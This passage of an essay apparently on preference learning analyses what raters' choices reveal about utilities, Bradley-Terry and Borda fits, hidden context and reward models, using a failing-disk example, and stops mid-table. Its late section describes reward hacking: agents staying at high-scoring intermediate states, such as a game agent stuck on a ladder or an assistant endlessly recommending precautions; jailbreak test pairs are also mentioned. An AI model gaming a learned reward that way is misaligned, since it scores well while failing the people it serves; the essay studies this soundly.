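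A contradiction at least reveals a problem. More often, the learner will find utilities that fit the choices but are wrong. Suppose a rater has the usual utilities for the disk but treats a one-in-ten chance of total loss as three in ten. A is worth 70 to this rater, so they pick B. A learner that assumes the rater used the stated probabilities infers that total loss has a utility below $-160$, when its utility is 0. If the same rater treats a 40 percent risk as 40 percent, they would accept C, worth 60, over a certain half of the files, worth 50. The learner values C at less than $-4$ and would refuse it on the rater's behalf.

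*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) studies this error in robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. It replaces plain averages with cumulative prospect theory, a later form of Tversky and Kahneman's theory. When the simulated human was sensitive to risk, the reward learned with that theory led to better decisions than the reward learned with plain averages. The method has not yet been tested on people. Replacing human raters with language models may not help, since Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicts those models' choices too.

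Defenders of expected utility reply that Allais's description of the outcomes leaves out regret. Winning nothing after turning down a certain \$2,400 brings regret, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing when no sure prize was on offer. Once regret is included, the choices no longer conflict. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utity* (2026) formalizes this by including in each outcome what the other options would have brought, and shows that the usual choices then satisfy independence. But this makes preferences much harder to learn, because "total loss after rejecting B" and "total loss after rejecting C" become different outcomes, and what the learner finds out from one pair of responses no longer carries over to the next. Redescribing outcomes in this way without limit could also make any choice consistent with expected utility.

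Lara Buchak's 2013 theory instead keeps the same outcomes but averages them differently. In it, a person has utilities, probabilities and a separate attitude to risk, which determines how much weight the worse possibilities get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts such attitudes among four major challenges to expected utility as an account of rational preference. If Buchak is right, a cautious rater has made no mistake and an AI acting for that rater should be cautious too, but if expected utility is the correct standard, the AI should correct for the caution. On either view, the learner has to estimate attitude to risk separately from utility, which requires choices at several levels of risk.

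### Whose probabilities

The limit of $-160$ also depends on the rater believing that one disk in ten is broken. Keep the share of worn disks at one in ten and vary the rest:

| Rater's estimate of broken disks | What choosing A implies about total loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Worth more than $-2{,}230$ |
| 10 in 100 | Worth more than $-160$ |
| 30 in 100 | Worth more than about $-7$ |

The same choice could come from someone who dreads losing files but thinks it very unlikely, or from someone who thinks it fairly likely but hardly minds.

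Savage's theorem recovers probabilities and utilities together, but only from preferences over all those imaginary options. Under Jeffrey's weaker conditions, two different pairs of probability and utility functions can fit every preference a person has, and the two probability functions can even differ on which of two events is more likely.

The problem is worse with realistic amounts of data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents choosing under uncertainty and tried to estimate their beliefs and utilities from their choices. The choices constrained both only weakly, because a change in the estimated beliefs could offset a change in the estimated utilities. Helzner then replaced some of these choices with the same number of choices between gambles with stated probabilities. In principle, such choices are enough to identify the utilities,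 but including them narrowed the estimates by less than 1 percent.

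## Fifth reading: the choice judges the response, not its outcomes

The problem of separating a rater's beliefs from their utilities doesn't arise if the rater used neither to choose. A rater can pick A because it is clearer, more polite or closer to a written guideline, without thinking about what will happen to the files. The label then records only the rater's judgement that A meets some standard for responses better than B does. Radiologists judge X-rays in a similar way when they rate one image as better than another, even if it shows a worse fracture.

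Some labels can only be judgments of the response itself. Lambert describes preference pairs that developers build automatically by asking a model to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to write only in lowercase and once without. A program checks for capitals, and the lowercase response becomes the chosen one. Nobody has considered what either text would do for a reader, yet the pair enters training in the same form as a rater's choice between A and B.

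On this reading, the choice of A over B leaves all 24 rankings of the four outcomes open. Von Wright's rules don't apply, since they concern preferences between states of affairs and the rater has graded two texts. If the rater chose A because it gave one direct command, the learner may still pick C over B because C does the same, but that reason has nothing to do with the files. The label doesn't record the rater's standard, so the learner has to infer it from many labels.

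### Good of its kind

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that RLHF labels are typically "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements of the response, such as how well it follows instructions. Such a judgement doesn't settle what would be good for the user overall, and a reward model trained on these judgements may be a poor guide outside the context where developers collected them.

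They conclude that an AI should meet norms suited to its role, and that a machine can learn those norms from raters' choices. For a general-purpose assistant, the norm is to act as a good assistant would. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and may refuse to harm others. By that standard, a response that explained the risk of a repair and let the user decide might be better than both A and B.

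*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this account of labels and adds that labels stay fixed after collection while users and the world change. But the main evidence for this account is the questions developers ask labelers, and some of those questions concern outcomes. OpenAI, for example, asked which response was more likely to harm the user.

### Three roles for a rater

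Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgement can play. Each has different implications for outcomes:

- **Extension:** raters decide as the developer's own staff would, and the staff can overrule them. A label bears on outcomes only if the staff judge responses by their outcomes.
- **Evidence:** raters give independent evidence about a fact, or about what a community believes or prefers. A label bears on outcomes if the question does. "Is this dose correct?" requires no utilities, while "Would this advice harm the user?" depends on both $p$ and $u$.
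- **Authority:** a representative group of raters settles how the AI should behave, much as a legislature would. Their choice gives the developer a reason to act without being evidence for any claim, so it implies nothing about outcomes, whatever the raters had in mind.

Suppose three out of four raters pick A over B. Under extension, the fourth rater probably made a mistake. If the choices are evidence about a community, they suggest that about a quarter of its members prefer B. Under authority, A may simply have won the vote. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those four choices gives A the same lead under all three interpretations.

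Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's team wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", which fits the extension role. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence role better, because Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. DeepMind asked raters whether responses broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", which a rater can apply without knowing whether the advice would make money.

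### What raters do with their instructions

OpenAI published its full labelling instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. OpenAI told raters to check the model's responses to "ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that raters can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own idea of harm or the community's. Raters will probably decide this differently, so labels in one dataset can require different readings.

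Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much room raters have for their own judgement and how they use it. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair better followed each principle. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
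- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some the other. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, raters went against it 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF's general labels. They call this rate "arbitrariness".

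The name overstates what they measured. The 21 principles were not the raters' guidelines, and Anthropic had let its raters decide what counted as harmless. GPT-4o applied the principles, and its own choices went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time. The figures therefore measure how often this list, as GPT-4o applies it, fails to predict a rater's choice. A rater who departed from the list may have followed another standard, thought about consequences or made a mistake.

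When principles favored different responses, Buyl and colleagues counted how often raters sided with each principle, then used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a weight to each one. No principle prevailed in every conflict, but Anthropic's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave little weight to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

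Reward models can learn such an ordering from labels alone. Two that Buyl and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data ordered 14 and 21 percent of the pairs of principles differently from the raters. The language models they then trained with those reward models differed from the raters on 71 and 44 percent of the pairs, no better than the models they started from. Even a perfect ordering would rank principles, not outcomes. A learner can't infer how bad it is to lose every file from the fact that raters usually put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

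### When people know they are training an AI

Raters usually know that their choices will train an AI, and knowing this can change what people choose. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied 213 people playing the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split \$10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

All the participants played the second role. About half of them learned that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and they rejected offers of \$3 or less more often than the others did. The two groups treated fairer offers alike. Participants received 5 percent of their winnings from one round, so rejecting \$3 cost at most 15 cents. In a second experiment, people also rejected unfair offers more often when only other participants would meet the AI.

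Accepting \$2 paid the same in both groups. A learner that treated each answer as a preference between sums of money would therefore infer different utilities for the two groups. Outcomes could still explain the difference if the people training the AI also cared about its later offers.

Later results make that explanation less likely. TRIADS, a research institute at Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the results were very similar when participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), by the same researchers, people training an AI rejected unfair offers even though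 accepting them would have earned them more both at the time and later.

These results suggest that people were applying a rule about fairness, perhaps out of habit. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experiments don't rule out a concern for outcomes, because someone who dislikes being treated unfairly may count unfairness as part of the outcome. The sums were tiny, and a bargaining game differs from comparing two texts. Still, a rater might similarly choose the response they think an AI ought to give, even if, as a user, they would want the other one.

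### Standards that rest on results

Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, can accept all this and still find information about outcomes in the labels. Developers want accurate advice about disks, for example, because people who follow inaccurate advice lose files. If a standard like this exists because it usually leads to good results, a label based on it gives some indirect information about which results are good.

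Philosophers allow for this by separating a *standard of rightness*, which determines whether a choice is right, from a *decision procedure*, which people use to choose. A surgical team follows a checklist because patients do better when it does, although the checklist may not mention survival. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the same distinction when they discuss how to combine many people's preferences. They treat the preferences developers collect as information about what people care about. They accept that good results might justify an AI's norms, but would rather base the norms on fair agreement, because people are unlikely ever to agree on a single scale for ranking all consequences.

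### "Always advise a backup first"

Suppose a developer's guideline is "always advise a backup first", and a rater therefore picks B over A. A learner that compares averages would again infer that total loss has a utility below $-160$, when its true utility is 0. The rater would have picked B however good or bad total loss was, so the choice is no evidence of how the rater values it.

The people who wrote the guideline may well have been thinking of total loss. But they were choosing a rule for every prompt about a failing disk. Let $q$ be the average share of broken disks across those prompts, and keep the share of worn disks at one in ten. Advising a repair every time then averages $100(1-q) + q\,u(\text{loss})$, and advising a backup every time averages $77 - 30q$. The backup rule is better if

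$$u(\text{loss}) < 70 - \frac{23}{q}$$

With $q$ at 0.1, the limit is still $-160$. If the writers thought 40 percent of such disks were broken, the limit would be 12.5, which is consistent with the true utility of 0. The guideline would then be right on average, even though it selects the worse response for this user's disk.

A learner can therefore infer something about total loss from the choice of B only if it has information about which cases the guideline's writers had in mind, how likely they thought each outcome was and what other rules they considered. A preference dataset records none of this. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because a thousand choices of B under this guideline repeat one decision by its writers. A learner that treats them as a thousand separate judgements will assign very high confidence to a utility that no rater expressed.

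The inferred utility may also reflect the developer's preferences rather than users'. Coyne points out that companies have a reputational interest in how their models talk to users. A developer might adopt the backup rule because a story about its AI destroying someone's files would embarrass it, even if many users would accept the risk.

A learner that infers only the guideline avoids these mistakes and correctly ranks B above C. It can't rank A against C, because neither advises a backup. It would also recommend a backup for a disk so fragile that copying it would destroy the files, because the labels don't connect the guideline to its purpose.

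### Changing the odds but not the text

An experimenter could find out whether a rater is applying a standard by changing the facts and leaving both responses as they are. Each rater would see A and B with a note on how many disks like this one turn out to be broken. With the utilities used so far, raters would choose as follows (a dash means that the rule doesn't rank the two responses):

| How the rater chooses | 0% broken | 10% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
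|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome must be better | A | – | – | – | B |
| Best case | A | A | A | A | B |
| Median outcome | A | A | A | B | B |
| Average utility | A | A | B | B | B |
| "Always advise a backup first" | B | B | B | B | B |

Everyone who compares outcomes picks A when no disk is broken and B when every disk is broken. A rater who applies the backup guideline always picks B, and one who favours short, direct commands might always pick A. The choices in the two extreme cases therefore show whether outcomes matter to the rater at all, and those in the middle columns help show how the rater compares outcomes.

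A rater who ignored the note would also give the same answer every time, so the experimenter has to check that raters read and believed it. The responses must also not contain any odds. If A contained the claim that a repair nearly always works, that claim would become false as the share of broken disks rose, and a rater who cared only about accuracy would switch to B. Some standards also refer to outcomes directly. A rater following the guideline "advise whatever usually works best" would switch at the same point as one who compares medians, so the experimenter could not tell the two apart from their labels.

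Conversely, the experimenter could rewrite B in a friendlier tone without changing its advice. If the user would act the same way on either version, the outcome distribution stays the same, and a rater who compares only outcomes has no reason to change their choice. Researchers have also tried rewording the question to the rater, which changes the standard for judging the responses.

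## What a fitted reward model takes the choice to mean

Developers rarely run experiments like these before training. They fit Bradley-Terry scores to the labels they have, using the same procedure whether raters weighed the odds, pictured one result or followed a guideline. The meaning of the fitted score therefore depends on how the raters chose. Two simple assumptions about how they chose give very different scores for the disk.

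### Raters who weigh the odds

Suppose each rater judges by average utility, as in the fourth reading, but makes errors. At the moment of choosing, response $y$ seems to the rater to be worth

$$\tilde u(y) = \frac{\mathrm{EU}(y)}{s} + \varepsilon_y$$

where $\varepsilon_y$ is a random error, drawn separately for each response from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). The rater picks A whenever $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $(\mathrm{EU}(A)-\mathrm{EU}(B))/s$. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, a standard fact that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also uses, so the chance of choosing A is $\sigma\big((\mathrm{EU}(A)-\mathrm{EU}(B))/s\big)$, the formula from the fourth reading.

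The Bradley-Terry model gives this probability as $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the fit reproduces the true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can. Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, the two differences must then be equal, which means that

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{EU}(y)}{s} + c(x)$$

The score is expected utility, up to a scale $s$ and a constant $c$ that can differ from prompt to prompt. With $s = 16$, A scores 1 point above B, and C scores 0.88 below B. The score also depends on how bad a total loss is. If total loss were worth $-200$ instead of 0, A would average 70 and score 0.25 below B.

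This result depends on raters making errors. A rater who made none would pick A every time, whether A was better by 16 units of utility or by one. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that fitting such unanimous labels could push the gap in scores towards infinity unless something in the training limits it. The raters must also have the same utilities and the same $s$. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters with different rewards.

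### Raters who picture one outcome

Now suppose that each rater sees or imagines one outcome for each response, with the probabilities in the disk table, and picks the better one without error. One rater remembers a repair that worked, and another remembers a disk that died. Response A ends in full recovery 90 percent of the time, which beats anything B can bring. The rest of the time it ends in total loss, which loses to anything B can bring. A therefore wins 90 percent of comparisons, and the fitted gap is

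$$r(A)-r(B) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$$

The fitted score depends on how often a response wins, not on the utilities of its outcomes. If total loss is worth $-200$, A's average utility is 70 and B's is 74, but raters still pick A nine times in ten, so the gap between their scores is still 2.20. C, the harsher repair command, beats B 60 percent of the time, so its score is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, higher than B's.

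| Fitted gap | Raters weigh the odds, total loss worth 0 | Raters weigh the odds, total loss worth −200 | Raters picture one outcome, either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.00 | −0.25 | 2.20 |
| C over B | −0.88 | −5.88 | 0.41 |

A developer can't distinguish the two kinds of rater by their choices between A and B, because raters who weigh the odds with $s$ at about 7.3 would also pick A 90 percent of the time. Comparisons of C with B would separate them, because the raters who weigh the odds would pick C only 13 percent of the time and the others would pick it 60 percent of the time. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt doesn't contain both comparisons.

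### Hidden context and the Borda count

The outcome a rater pictures is an example of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context also includes who the rater is, which instructions they had, and passing errors of judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which introduced the term, gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' choices gives information about the grants a low score, even though it matters greatly to the minority who need it and is only a minor inconvenience to the others.

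With hidden context, there may be no scores that fit all the choices. If raters who picture one outcome also compare A with C, many picture the same result for both. If each tie counts as half a win, A wins 65 percent of the time. But if A scores 2.20 points above B and C scores 0.41 above B, then A scores 1.79 above C, which implies that A wins 86 percent of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem describes the compromise that the fit reaches. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, averaged over the hidden context. The *Borda count* of $a$ is its average share of wins against all $n$ responses, including a tie with itself:

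$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century. The theorem is that $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$, assuming that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and training can set each response's score independently.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the lowest possible loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference, and this happens only when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

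$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) = n\,\mathrm{BC}(a)$$

If we replace $r(a)$ on the left with a variable $t$, the sum is a strictly increasing function of $t$, and the function is the same for every response. So a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

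In the disk example, the Borda counts are 0.68 for A, 0.48 for C and 0.33 for B. A's fitted score is about 1.6 points higher than B's, and C's is about 0.7 higher than B's. A language model trained on those scores would learn to favour the harsher repair command over the backup.

### When winning often and being better on average agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility under certain conditions. They treat each response's utility as its average plus a random remainder that depends on the hidden context. The result holds if the remainders are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. The errors of raters who weigh the odds meet these conditions, but the outcomes that raters picture don't, because A's range from 0 to 100 and B's only from 50 to 80. Advice that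 usually works and occasionally ruins someone will fail the conditions almost by definition.

A fitted reward model can fail to rank the best response first even when the majority favours the better response in every pair. In one of their examples, option $a$ is worth 10 in 60 percent of contexts and 0 in the rest, option $b$ is worth 3 in 90 percent of contexts and 1 in the rest, and option $c$ is always worth 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair most raters choose the option with the higher average. But $b$ beats $c$ in 90 percent of contexts, which raises its Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for $a$, so the fit ranks $b$ first.

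No other way of processing the same labels would solve the problem in general. Suppose one option is worth 0 to every rater. In one case, a second option is worth 3 to half the raters and $-1$ to the other half. In another case, it is worth 1 to half and $-3$ to the other half. The second option's average value is 1 in the first case and $-1$ in the second, but raters split evenly in both. Any method that uses only the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

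Borda's rule has the merit of favouring responses that many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves. The learned reward also ranks two responses correctly if all the hidden contexts agree on which is better, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows. A real reward model is less certain to do this, because its scores share parameters and training can't set each one freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a linear function of a response's features, the fitted model can rank one response above another even if every rater preferred the second.

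If developers replace several raters' labels with the majority's choice, the fitted model instead ranks responses by the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many other responses each one beats by majority. A's 90 percent win over B would then count no more than C's 60 percent win.

### The score depends on which other responses were compared

A Borda count is an average over the other responses in the data, so changing those responses can change the ranking. Suppose the dataset also contains three paraphrases of a response that always leads to total loss, such as advice to reformat the disk. B always beats them. C beats them when it succeeds and ties when it fails, for a win rate of 80 percent. The Borda count of B rises to 0.67 and that of C to 0.64, so B now ranks above C. It takes at least three paraphrases to reverse the ranking.

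Shirali and colleagues show that this sensitivity remains with unlimited data and also affects direct preference optimization. In an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent reverses the ranking of the other two.

They also show how a response with a lower average reward can get the highest score. In their example, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of $4/3$, and medium ones have 1. But a medium summary gets the highest score because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with either of the others. Shirali and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car. "Not at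 all likely" had the highest average reward, as estimated from political groups' responses, but a milder answer that was no group's first choice had the highest Borda count.

Language models make the problem worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. This keeps the scores stable when someone adds a near-copy, but a developer still has to decide how to measure the distance between two texts.

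Knowing a little about who made each choice would also help. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each comparison with another by the same person allows a partial correction towards the average reward. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of rater, under some assumptions about how preferences relate to a response's features. For the disk, however, two choices by the same rater reveal little about utility if that rater pictures a new outcome each time.

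### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed detecting hidden context with *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a distribution of scores. They tried two versions. One learns a mean and a variance for each response, and the other learns the probability of each of ten evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons by maximising the probability that a random draw from the chosen response's distribution is higher than a draw from the rejected one's.

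They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The prompts largely revealed which standard the raters had used, so the researchers made the standard a hidden context by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model failed on a pair if it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

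| Reward model | Training labels | Failures on jailbreaks | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

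The distributions did reveal the hidden context. In the mean-and-variance model, the text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in utility when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77 percent with harmlessness labels alone, and 53 percent with both. But ranking responses by the mean of the distribution let more jailbreaks succeed than ranking them by a single score. Ranking each response by the lowest 1 percent of its distribution let fewer succeed, but the researchers chose to be cautious in this way, and the raters had not expressed that preference.

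For raters who picture one outcome, such a model could learn that A occasionally does worse than B, but not how much worse, because the training uses only which of two draws is higher. Valuing a total loss at 0 or at $-200$ produces the same labels, and so the same distribution.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine a related gap in the mean-and-variance version: comparisons can't fix the scale of the means and standard deviations, just as they couldn't separate $u$ from $s$ in the fourth reading. Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, which record whether the response's utility exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on a standard normal curve that match the two shares of yes answers, the standard deviation $d$ and mean $m$ are

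$$d = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + d\,z_1$$

Suppose a response exceeds 40 in 90 percent of cases and 80 in half of them. Then $z_1$ is 1.28 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is about 31. The method outperformed earlier ones on four datasets where raters disagree. The labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges.

The formula would divide by zero on response A, which exceeds both thresholds in exactly 90 percent of cases because its outcomes form two separate clusters rather than a bell curve. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the bell curve with distributions that can have several peaks. On data with repeated human ratings, these models produced several peaks more often for the responses that people disagreed about most. The peaks show how raters are divided, but ratings given before anyone follows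 the advice don't measure what happened to the files.

### Giving the reward model the context

Another approach is to identify the context explicitly, then judge which response is better in that context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues do this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They prove that the error in the final score is at most the error from misjudging responses in a known context plus the error from misidentifying the context.

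One dataset contains over 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which changing the context reverses the preference. For example, a prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay with nutritional facts is better for a student in a nutrition class, while one about restaurant profits is better for a student in a business competition. Without the context, an existing reward model picked the right response 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. With a short statement of what mattered, the model reached 86.7 percent, and further training on such examples raised this to 98.5 percent.

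Existing reward models often scored responses as usual even when the context called for a different judgement. Pitis and colleagues tested them on questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers, with an instruction to prefer bad responses. A model that followed the instruction should have mostly disagreed with the voters. One existing model still agreed with them 65 percent of the time, and the model that Pitis and colleagues had retrained agreed 52 percent of the time.

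More recent results suggest the difficulty persists when the context is a list of a user's past choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reversed every choice in such lists, so that each described a user with opposite tastes, and found that the reward model barely adjusted. It proposes training the model briefly on each user's choices at the time of use. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, cites the Borda theorem as the reason its model takes recorded facts about the context as inputs instead of averaging over them.

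For the disk, the context would be a note saying whether it is sound, worn or broken. A reward model could learn from this that A is better on sound and worn disks and B on broken ones. If a user doesn't know the disk's condition, the model would have to average its scores for the three conditions, weighted by their probabilities. That average is right only if the gaps in score match the gaps in utility. As the fourth reading explained, raters who know the condition and choose without error provide no information about those gaps.

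### When the score treats a means as an end

When raters consider how likely each outcome is, a reward model can use their choices to rank responses, because its scores then include the benefits they expect later. Including those benefits causes trouble when an AI acts in many steps and collects a score at each one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy.

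They separate the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is to be there now, from its *value*, which also counts the rewards it is likely to lead to. A learned score that mixes the two pays an agent for being close to a goal. One might expect this to do little harm, since it encourages the agent to go where people want it to go. Marklund and colleagues give a three-state example in which it produces the worst possible behaviour:

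| State | True reward | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | $M$, a large number | Return to the common state |

Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be $1/98$. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 in every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step, which is the best it can do.

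Suppose the learned score gives the instrumental goal 5 points instead of $-1$, because reaching it is a sign of progress. The full trip earns $5 + 100 = 105$ points in 100 steps, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned score will stay there forever, and its true reward will be $-1$ at every step.

Much less distortion is enough. Marklund and colleagues describe the learned score, up to a constant and a scale, as

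$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $V$ is the value and $\beta$ is the degree of mixing. With the numbers above, the instrumental goal is worth about 97 more than the common state in value, nearly as much as the terminal goal's 99. The agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.021, so a score that is 97.9 percent reward and 2.1 percent value can already be enough. They prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ produce the same failure.

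Standard reward learning can cause this mixing. In robotics and games, raters often compare *trajectory segments*, which are short stretches of states and actions. The usual fit assumes that raters add up the rewards within each segment, but people also consider where a segment leaves the agent. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot that must reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. Two short paths that both stop before the treasure contain no reward, yet a person will prefer the one that heads towards it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters choose this way between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value, up to a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then gets stuck whenever $M$ is even slightly larger than 1, provided $\epsilon$ is small. Longer segments produce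 a mixture of reward and value.

They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. To finish the level, the player must climb a ladder and fetch a key, and finishing ends the game. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it could keep collecting high reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine the same pattern in an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients begin treatment by trying to resist a compulsion for about a minute and build up from there. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success and earns nothing more once the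 patient recovers, it could repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

The proofs cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to depart from their exact formula. The failure also requires repeated scoring, so it can't occur when a chatbot receives a single score for one complete response. It could occur if an assistant helps with the failing disk over a long conversation and receives a score at every turn. Advice to copy the disk first scores well because a recovery usually follows, and advice to check the copy or make another also scores well. An assistant trained to maximise the total could keep recommending precautions and never get to the repair.

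## Whether raters judge what happened or the decision behind it

Raters who compare two pieces of written advice choose before anyone has followed either one, whereas raters who compare trajectory segments see both what an agent did and what resulted. If the agent takes a sensible risk and loses, a rater who judges the result will mark the segment down, while a rater who judges the decision won't. Text comparisons can't separate these two kinds of rater as directly, so most of the evidence comes from people comparing short clips of games.

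### Three ways to score a clip

Researchers have proposed three formulas for what a rater compares. All three depend on the reward $r_t$ that the agent collects at each step $t$. They also use two averages. $V^*(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it acts as well as possible, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and acts as well as possible after that. For a segment $\tau$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$:

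- **Partial return** is the reward the agent collected during the segment:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

- **Regret** is how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

- **Change in expected return** is what the agent collected, plus what the end state promises, minus what the start promised:

$$\Delta(\tau) = G(\tau) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

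Regret here means the difference between two averages, not the feeling that defenders of expected utility use to explain Allais's choices. Each formula becomes a model of choice when it replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry model, with lower regret counting as better.

Suppose the clips show users following advice about a failing disk. The reward arrives as files are recovered, the utilities are the same as before, and the user makes no further decisions. Advice A has the highest average utility, so $V^*$ at the start is 90.

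| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all the files are back | 100 | +10 | 0 |
| A: the repair has worked, and the files are about to reappear | 0 | +10 | 0 |
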